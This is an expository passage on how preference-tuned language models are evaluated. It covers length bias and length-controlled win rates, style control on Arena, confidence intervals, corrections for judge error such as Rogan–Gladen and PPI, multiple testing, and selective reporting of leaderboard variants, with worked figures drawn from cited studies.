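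They also compared the regression with two other corrections. The first averages the win rate on answers longer than the opponent's with the win rate on shorter answers. It had a correlation of 0.95 with Arena, but the same truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points because very few answers remained in one group. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It had a correlation of 0.96, and truncation raised its score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression.

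### The same DPO gain against length-matched answers

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) corrected for length by changing the baseline answers rather than adjusting the score afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each answer from the tested model with the GPT-4 Turbo answer in the same range.

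They used this test on Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. DPO lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's average answer from 184 to 267 words.

| Test | Before DPO | After DPO | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 7.34% | 15.67% | 8.33 | 0.85 | 148 |
| Length-matched answers | 10.94% | 17.90% | 6.96 | 0.57 | 100 |

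The gain against length-matched answers is 16% smaller in percentage points but 33% smaller in log-odds. The same results could therefore support a claim that length explains about a sixth of the gain or about a third. The two figures differ because the length-matched win rates are closer to 50%, where a percentage point corresponds to a smaller change in log-odds. The smaller Tülu models show the same pattern, with reductions of 21% in percentage points and 44% in log-odds for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 32% and 47% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

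Neither calculation isolates length, because the opponent's answers differ between the two tests. AlpacaEval's standard GPT-4 Turbo answers average 364 words, much longer than Tülu's. In the length-matched test, the opponent can also change when tuning lengthens the model's answers. DPO moved Tülu's average length from below 200 words to above it, so many of its answers would have been compared with answers from the 200–400 word set instead of the 0–200 word set. The 200–400 set was much stronger, winning 47.3% of comparisons against AlpacaEval's standard answers, while the 0–200 set won 20.7%.

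The length-matched gain therefore measures how much Tülu improved compared with what GPT-4 Turbo could do with a similar increase in length. Even if Tülu's added words are useful, they add little to this gain.

### The dispute over the controlled score

Hu and colleagues also tested the length-controlled win rate against human choices. They gave GPT-4 Turbo three prompts and compared the results with its standard answers. One prompt asked for concise answers, another for detailed ones, and the third, which they called "Quality Enhancement", for detailed, relevant and logical ones. Five raters judged each batch of about 100 answers, drawn from a group of 25 people with expertise in language models.

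| Prompt | People | LLM judge, raw | LLM judge, length-controlled | People, against length-matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81% | 15.96% | 35.16% | 29.56% |
| Detailed | 61.61% | 65.83% | 54.13% | 56.02% |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.70% | 70.16% | 49.37% | 58.88% |

The raw scores are within about 5 points of the human win rates against the standard answers, but the controlled score for concise answers is 24 points too high. Hu and colleagues conclude that length strongly affects what people prefer, and that corrections for it made after the judgement are unreliable.

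Dubois and colleagues define the controlled score as an estimate of what the result would be if both answers had the same length. They state as a limitation that this may not be the comparison a reader wants. People in the study chose between answers of different lengths, so their choices are expected to differ from the controlled score whenever length affects preference.

The last column of the table is a fairer test of the counterfactual, because people compared answers in the same length range. For concise answers, the controlled score of 35.16% is much closer to this human result (29.56%) than to the original one (10.81%). For detailed answers, it is within 2 points of the human result, but for the third prompt it is 9.5 points too low.

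The reply is weaker for the other two models that Hu and colleagues tested. People preferred Llama 3 70B's concise answers to length-matched answers 7.24% of the time, and Qwen1.5 72B's 8.56% of the time, but the length-controlled scores were 25.73% and 31.03%. The matching may explain part of the gap, since it puts 30-word and 190-word answers in the same range. Also, when a model's answers are nearly always shorter than the opponent's, the regression has to predict results at equal length from very few cases near equal length.

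A controlled score is therefore a poor predictor of which model users will choose. When a model's answers are unusually short, the score may also be a poor estimate of how the two models would compare at equal length. It is more informative when the models' answer lengths overlap on many prompts.

### When length is a bias

A judge's preference for long answers is a bias only relative to some standard. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when people prefer the longer answer minus its accuracy when they prefer the shorter one. If those accuracies are 80% and 60%, the length bias is 20 percentage points. A judge that favours long answers exactly when people do has no bias by this measure.

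*PRIMEAPE* (2026) also compares model judges with human raters. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers more than the human raters did, by 11.3 points, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points. Two smaller models favoured them about 2 points less than the raters did. When the raters called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A correction suited to one judge or language may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

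Agreement with people is a reasonable standard if the aim is to replace human raters, but people can also overrate long answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short.

A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes something the reader needs, such as the train times in a travel plan. In the medical comparisons by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average among the eight answers, even after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it. That average doesn't show whether the extra length was padding or useful content, such as a warning about a dangerous drug interaction.

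Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that their judge responded to more than word count. When they repeated GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times, the win rate fell below 50%. When they asked for new answers of increasing length, the win rate rose to 71.2% at an average of 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words. The controlled win rate fell much further between those two lengths, from 54.3% to 36.2%.

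*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) removes length effects from a reward model by estimating the average reward at each answer length and subtracting it from the scores of answers of that length. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. The method assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better for a set of prompts, it also removes some of the reward they earned for quality.

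Someone choosing a model to release needs to know whether users prefer its answers as written, so the raw human win rate is more relevant. A researcher asking whether DPO improved the content of answers or only changed their length needs an equal-length comparison. Reporting both scores and each model's average answer length lets readers answer either question. Stiennon and colleagues reported both scores for their Reddit summaries.

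### Formatting and tone

The same regression can include other features. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control for Arena, which the group then ran. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model, namely answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

Each style feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then put on a common scale. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens therefore differ much more (0.33 before scaling) than answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02). The fit estimates the model strengths (β) and the style coefficients together, but the adjusted ratings use only β. The style coefficients are the same for every model, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model.

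Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise evenly matched answer has a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists. Controlling for formatting alone therefore also removes some of the effect of length.

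Style control changed some ranks greatly, even though the votes were the same:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Models could share a rank, so Grok-2-mini's fall from 6th to 18th does not mean that exactly 12 models overtook it. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first under every correction. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

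Arena's votes come from people, so style control removes preferences that its visitors expressed. Whether that makes the rating fairer depends on whether a reader considers clear headings part of a good answer. LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression may attribute voters' preference for accuracy to length. The group proposed randomised trials that would vary length and formatting directly.

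In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to Arena's regression. A language model classified each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

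These win rates also reflect differences in tone. With length and formatting in the regression, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, so emojis on their own had little measurable effect.

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell when the regression controlled for style and sentiment, while Claude 3.7 rose. Arena had already said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Maverick was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Maverick's fall is consistent with that customisation having affected its style and tone, but the regression isn't enough to establish what Meta's training changed.

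Other leaderboards control for different features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a Bradley–Terry ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Two style-controlled ratings can therefore remove different effects, and neither measures accuracy. If voters prefer a model's confident false answers for reasons other than the controlled features, that advantage remains in its adjusted rating.

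## Uncertainty, judge error and selective reporting

A win rate, with or without length correction, is an estimate based on a limited set of prompts, usually one training run, and a judge that makes mistakes. Each of these adds error, and researchers add more if they report only the best of several results.

### Sampling error

Suppose a tuned model wins 58% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Another sample of 805 similar instructions would have given a slightly different figure. For a share p of N independent verdicts,

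standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

which is 1.74 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.4 points, either way, so it runs from 54.6% to 61.4%. On the Elo scale, the tuned model's lead is between 32 and 81 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts.

This formula applies to plain wins and losses. AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, which vary less, so the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N. If that standard deviation is 0.35, the interval extends 2.4 points either way.

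Both calculations assume independent verdicts. If ten raters judge the responses to each of 80 prompts, there are 800 verdicts, but those on the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that suits the tuned model will produce several wins. Researchers should then calculate the interval from the 80 prompt averages.

### Comparing two tuned models prompt by prompt

Suppose model X wins 467 of 805 comparisons with a fixed opponent (58.0%) and model Y wins 443 (55.0%). If we treat these as separate samples, X leads by 3.0 points, plus or minus 4.8, which could easily be chance. But both models answered the same prompts, and some prompts are easier for both.

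| | Y wins | Y loses |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | 403 | 64 |
| X loses | 40 | 298 |

Only the 104 prompts with different results affect the gap between the models. If b is the number that only X wins and c the number that only Y wins,

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

This gives a standard error of 1.26 points, so X leads by 3.0 points, plus or minus 2.5, and chance is a less likely explanation for the lead. The interval is narrower because the two models tend to win and lose on the same prompts. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 396 prompts instead of 104. Readers can count these differences if the verdicts for every prompt are published, but can't work them out from two win rates with separate intervals.

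### Training seeds

These intervals describe particular trained models. Running the same recipe again with a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the data, gives a different policy.

Suppose the true win rate has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. One run's win rate is then uncertain by 5.2 points either way, instead of 3.4, as an estimate of what the training method achieves. The uncertainty in X's lead over Y grows from 2.5 points to 6.1. X may well be the better model, but that isn't good evidence that its training method is better. More prompts cannot reduce the variation between seeds, so researchers have to train more than once.

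*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) measured how much accuracy varies across seeds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.61 points over three seeds in one experiment and 2.27 points over five seeds in another. Two DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Variation in accuracy is only a rough guide to how much win rates vary.

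Li also found that the software that ordered the training data had ignored the seed. Three DPO runs with different seeds were therefore identical, and each scored exactly 51.18%, which made the result look perfectly stable. After Li fixed the error, the average over three seeds was 49.08%.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

More prompts and more seeds do not remove a judge's systematic errors. Researchers can correct for these if they know how often the judge errs in each direction. Taking human preference as the truth, two rates describe the judge:

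- **Sensitivity, q1,** is the probability that the judge picks the tuned model when people prefer it.
- **Specificity, q0,** is the probability that the judge picks the opponent when people prefer the opponent.

Let θ be the true win rate and p the judge's. The judge picks the tuned model either correctly, when people prefer it, or wrongly, when they prefer the opponent:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

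Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from research on medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Two invented judges both report a win rate of 58%:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (q1) | 75% | 85% |
| Specificity (q0) | 75% | 65% |
| Reported win rate | 58% | 58% |
| Calculation | 0.33 / 0.50 | 0.23 / 0.50 |
| True win rate | 66% | 46% |
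| Agreement with people | 75% | 74% |

Judge A errs equally in both directions, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and halves the tuned model's measured lead. Judge B favours the tuned model and makes its loss look like a win. The two judges agree with people at almost the same overall rate, so readers can't correct the win rate if a paper reports only agreement.

A judge can be accurate at one win rate and biased at others. Its errors cancel only when the true win rate θ equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 50% for Judge A and 70% for Judge B. The reported win rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

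If a judge has the same error rates on two tuned models, the true gap between them is the reported gap divided by q0 + q1 − 1. With either judge here, a reported gap of 4 points means a true gap of 8. But the rates can differ between models, so researchers need human labels for both.

### Combining human and judge labels

Researchers have to estimate q0 and q1 from pairs that people have also judged, and this adds uncertainty. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same human labels without estimating the two rates. It measures the judge's average error on the pairs with human labels and subtracts it from the judge's result on the other pairs.

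Suppose a judge picks the tuned model on 58% of 805 pairs. On another 200 pairs, chosen at random from the same source, people pick it 64% of the time and the judge picks it 55% of the time. The judge's figure is 9 points too low on these 200 pairs, so prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds 9 points to the original 58%, for an estimate of 67%.

The same calculation can start from the human result. The judge's win rate was 3 points lower on the 200 pairs than on the rest, which suggests that they were slightly unfavourable to the tuned model. PPI therefore adds 3 points to the human figure of 64%. If the judge is unreliable, the full 3 points is too much, so a refinement called PPI++ adds only a fraction λ of it:

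θ = human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on the other pairs − judge's win rate on the labelled pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best value depends on the judge's accuracy and the numbers of human and judge labels. For Judge A it is about 0.37, which gives 65.1%.

The standard variance formulas show what each method would achieve with Judge A and these numbers of pairs, if the true win rate is 66%:

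| Method | 95% interval, points either way |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 3.4, but centred on 58% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 13.8 |
| PPI | 7.6 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 6.6 |
| PPI++ | 5.9 |

The uncorrected result has the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does better, but only by about as much as adding 45 human labels would. Even with unlimited verdicts from Judge A, the PPI++ interval would shrink only to ±5.8 points, so for a judge of this quality the number of human labels is the main constraint.

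### Tests of the corrections

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the Rogan–Gladen correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which on average reports a true rate of 50% as 60%. For each of 21 true rates, they ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 test items and 200 human-labelled items. At most of these rates, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

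They then used Arena votes on six early chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a random 10% of the pairs. The uncorrected win rate was biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The corrected intervals contained the human win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The extra uncertainty can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues measured how often each judge's results put all six chatbots in the same order as the human votes did. With human labels for 10% of the pairs, the correction raised this from 0% to 37% of the random splits for Gemini-3-Flash, but lowered it from 86% to 46% for GPT-4.1. With labels for 40% of the pairs, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its figure from 61% to 75%.

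Lee and colleagues also worked out when the correction gives a more precise result than the human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to do so, even with unlimited verdicts. None of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough on Arena comparisons with the chatbot Alpaca-13B. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

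In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with PPI. They proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for win-or-loss verdicts. They then tested the methods on Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, using between 414 and 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as labels.

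| Method | How often the 90% interval contained the human win rate | Width of the interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | From 0% to nearly always | Not reported |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 |

An interval 96 points wide is almost uninformative. The correction performed so badly because the judges were weak (in three of the six cases, q0 + q1 was only 1.14, where guessing gives 1) and there were only 41 to 49 human labels. The ordinary formula would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide from those labels alone, so adding hundreds of judge verdicts did not noticeably narrow the interval, even with PPI++.

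Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the human labels come from a different comparison than the one being measured. Suppose researchers labelled pairs from an earlier policy that won 50% of the time. Judge A's errors on those pairs cancel out, so PPI would leave the new policy's win rate at 58%, while Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 66%. Lee and colleagues showed the same effect in simulations.

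This advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same. If the new policy's longer answers change those rates from Judge A's to Judge B's, the estimate based on the old rates is still 66%, although the true win rate is 46%. Human labels on a random sample of the new pairs avoid both problems.

### Testing many methods at once

Each of these intervals accounts for chance in only one comparison. When researchers test many methods, one may look better by luck. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance by dividing the threshold by the number of tests.

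Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants of it, using each to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds. Correcting for the 19 comparisons lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026.

| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| Plain DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
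| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

None of the variants was significantly better than DPO after the correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse. A paper that compared only ORPO with DPO on the same runs could have reported a significant 4-point gain.

The result does not establish that the variants are equally good. With five seeds, a variant whose scores vary between seeds as much as DPO's did must beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li states that the design had 80% power to detect a 1-point gain, which is far too optimistic. The paper also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended training with identical losses on every seed. This is hard to reconcile with the spread in their accuracies, so the estimates of seed variation are doubtful too.

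The experiment also doesn't measure human preference. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at maths problems, and the score was the share of test problems with the right final answer in the expected format. In a smaller comparison that included DPO and SimPO, Li also used harder maths problems and general multiple-choice benchmarks, where the trained models were within about half a point of one another. None of these tests measures tone, tact or the right amount of detail. The study is good evidence that a 4-point gain can fail a stricter test, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer ORPO's answers to DPO's.

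### Private variants on Arena

A correction for multiple tests works only if readers know how many tests there were. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some companies had tested many unreleased models on Arena and published only the scores they chose. From battles collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta was testing shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to Arena.

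Publishing only the highest of several variants' scores inflates the reported score, even if the variants are identical, because the top variant is likely to have received lucky votes. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between.

The paper also reports simulations with more variants, but the results conflict. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20.

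In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The highest of 50 equally good variants will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. For 27 variants, the figure is about 13 points.

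LMArena also said that the two copies' intervals overlapped, so the gap was within normal statistical noise. That is correct, but the objection to selective publication still holds, because a company that publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from noise alone.

The much larger gains in the simulation require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. By the same arithmetic, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between their scores. An advantage of this kind will last as new people vote, and LMArena considers it good if the site helps companies find their best model. But a company that tests 20 variants has more chances to please Arena's visitors than a rival that submits one model, so the ranking partly reflects the number of attempts. LMArena says any provider may test as many variants as the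 site has capacity for. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that few knew this, since they found no private models from academic labs.

The gain that comes from noise shrinks as fresh votes arrive. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes after the selection reduce the error to about 5.5 points. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Excluding votes cast before the selection from the published score would remove the bias immediately.

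The same selection happens inside a single study when researchers report the best of ten checkpoints. If all ten are equally good and each wins about 58% of 805 comparisons, the highest win rate will be up to 2.7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it gives an unbiased figure.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. According to a press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the model seemed no better to them than others ranked below it. The likely explanation is that the version on Arena differed slightly from the one they could use and was "optimized for conversationality".

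More votes would not have fixed this problem, because they would only have measured the experimental version more precisely. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but here the public model with the same name did not have exactly the same weights or behaviour as the ranked one. A high Arena score is evidence about a released model only if the developer confirms that it is the version on the leaderboard.

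### Two votes out of 57,477

Even with no private testing, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes in an Arena dataset changed the top model. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, the researchers removed two votes out of 57,477, and first place switched between GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other.

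Huang and colleagues searched for these votes with a method that estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and then recalculates all the ratings exactly. Losses to weak models are especially influential because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a low probability. If a language model has a predicted 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nearly twice as strongly as a loss to an equally rated model would.

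The result therefore describes the worst case. There are about 1.7 billion ways to remove two votes, so removing two at random would be very unlikely to change the leader. The two models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4 with almost the same score, so the result doesn't suggest that a weak model could easily reach the top. It does mean that nobody should have treated their order as established, which overlapping confidence intervals would also have indicated.

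Rankings with larger gaps are harder to overturn. On MT-Bench, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements (2.74%) before the top model changed, though a smaller set might also have worked, because their method can miss some. They suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions made that ranking more stable. For the tuned model that won 467 of 805 comparisons, 129 wins (16% of the comparisons) would have to be deleted to bring it level with its opponent.

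## The same trained models under different metrics

Two studies can get different results for a training method because they trained different models or because of chance. When one study scores the same trained models in several ways, differences between the scores mostly come from the measurement. The metric can change the size of a gain, the order of the methods or even the sign of the gain. For example, GPT-4's judgment of whether DPO beat PPO changed with the judging prompt.

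### Llama 2 under three judges

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat in five rounds of RLHF. To save time and money, Meta chose among the candidate models in each round by their reward, and later had people check the major versions. All three judges below compared the model with ChatGPT.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | 1,586 on safety and 584 on helpfulness | Above 50% on both after the third round |
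| GPT-4 | The same | Over 60% for the latest version, but a smaller lead than under the reward models |
| People, three per prompt | About 4,000 on helpfulness | 36% wins and 31.5% ties for the largest model |

People preferred ChatGPT in the other 32.5% of comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win, Llama 2-Chat's win rate is 51.8%, which corresponds to a lead of about 12 Elo points. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If each prompt counts once, wins exceed losses by 3.5 percentage points, plus or minus 2.6. Meta described the two models as on par.

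The change of judge may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts changed too. The human evaluation covered only helpfulness and had no coding or reasoning prompts. Raters also agreed less on this comparison than on those with a clear winner.

Meta considered GPT-4 the more neutral judge, since Meta's own reward models might favour a policy trained to score well on them. On stored pairs of responses, however, the reward model matched the helpfulness choices of Meta's annotators more often than GPT-4 did, at 63.2% against 58.6%.

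To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the models with a reward model trained on public data, and the two sets of scores did not diverge. Reading the outputs revealed that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems, a problem that had not shown up in the scores, although the models were improving overall. Meta had trained the third version only on answers from the second, and in later rounds it also used the best answers from all earlier versions.

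### Human feedback against AI feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could replace the people who label preference pairs. They tuned one copy of a small SFT model with a reward model trained on human choices, and another with a reward model trained on a larger language model's choices, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People then ranked the answers on two tasks and marked each answer as harmless or harmful on a third, harmless dialogue.

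| Measure | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate over the SFT model | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate over the SFT model | 64% | 63% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless answers (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| The same, corrected for length | 78% | 91% |

The length correction is a logistic regression on the ratio of the two answers' lengths. The tuned models' summaries averaged 161 and 164 characters, against 132 for the SFT model. On summaries, the correction removed more than half of each method's lead over a 50% win rate, a larger share than length-matching removed from Tülu 2's DPO gain. It hardly changed the results for helpful dialogue and slightly raised the harmless rates.

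On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method was meaningfully better than the SFT model after the correction. Lee and colleagues mention this but leave the dataset out of their main results.

The win rates show no clear difference between the two methods, and in direct comparisons people preferred them about equally. RLAIF's harmless rate is 12 points higher. But the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than the one trained on AI labels for all three tasks, including harmless dialogue (72.1% against 69.7%).

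Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared two sets of AI labels for summaries, one from a simple prompt and one from a detailed prompt that asked the labelling model to reason first. The reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels matched human choices more often (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt's reward model.

The third task was scored by harmless rate because many pairs of answers were equally safe. RLAIF raised this rate from 64% to 88%, but a harmless rate is not directly comparable with a win rate. If two answers tie whenever both are harmless or both are harmful, the increase corresponds to a win rate of 62% when each tie counts as half a win. If ties are excluded instead, and the two models give harmful answers independently of each other, the win rate is about 80%.

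In a more recent study of AI labels, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a very small model on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and had it label the rest. When DPO gave more weight to the labels the small model was more confident about, it beat DPO on human labels. Their metric, called gold reward accuracy, is actually a hard win rate, the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scores the tuned model's answer above the SFT model's.

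Afzali and colleagues trained each SFT model on the preferred answers, so human and AI labels produced different SFT models. If they compared each policy with its own SFT model, the opponents also differed, and part of a higher score could come from a weaker opponent. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Nine preference-tuning methods on three benchmarks

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. It uses an answer's average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, and training pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's by a set margin. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared the method with eight others, starting from four SFT models. They trained two of these from base models and used existing instruct models for the other two.

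The table gives SimPO's score minus the best score among the other eight methods. The first three columns of figures are in percentage points, and the last two are in points on MT-Bench's 10-point scale.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | +4.1 | +8.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
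| Mistral 7B, instruct | +4.8 | +6.0 | −1.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | +3.8 | +4.8 | +5.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | +3.6 | +2.6 | +0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

SimPO ranks first in all four settings on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, it ranks first or ties for first in all four when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, but never ranks first when GPT-4 is. Meng and colleagues attribute small differences on MT-Bench to chance, since the benchmark has only 80 questions and the judge grades each answer separately.

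MT-Bench also missed a large difference. Removing SimPO's division by length made the model write long, repetitive answers. For the Mistral base model, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The MT-Bench grade fell from 6.0 to 5.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but stayed at 7.3 with GPT-4 as the judge.

The order of the other methods changes even more. These are the results for the Mistral instruct model, with each method's rank among the nine in brackets:

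| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 12.6% | 7.5 |
| SimPO | 32.1% (1) | 34.8% (1) | 21.0% (2) | 7.6 (joint 5) |
| R-DPO | 27.3% (2) | 24.5% (7) | 16.1% (9) | 7.5 (joint 8) |
| CPO | 23.8% (8) | 28.8% (2) | 22.6% (1) | 7.5 (joint 8) |
| IPO | 20.3% (9) | 20.3% (9) | 16.2% (8) | 7.8 (joint 1) |

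R-DPO is DPO with an added term that discourages the model from exploiting length. It ranks second when the score corrects for length and last on Arena-Hard, which did not correct for length in this study. CPO, which has no such term and gave answers 50% longer than SimPO's on average, ranks near the bottom on the length-corrected score and near the top on Arena-Hard. Length probably explains much of this reversal, but the sampling settings also differed. The models always chose the most probable next token on Arena-Hard, while their answers on AlpacaEval were sampled with some randomness.

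Correcting for length can shrink a gain or enlarge it. With the correction, SimPO's win-rate gain over the SFT model fell from 20.1 points to 15.0 on the Mistral instruct model, but rose from 15.2 to 18.7 on the Llama 3 instruct model. SimPO's length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw one in three of the four settings Meng and colleagues report, and lower on the Mistral instruct model. They describe it as consistently higher and take this as a sign that SimPO hardly exploits length. The argument is weak even for the three settings where it is higher, because the SFT models also score higher with the correction there.

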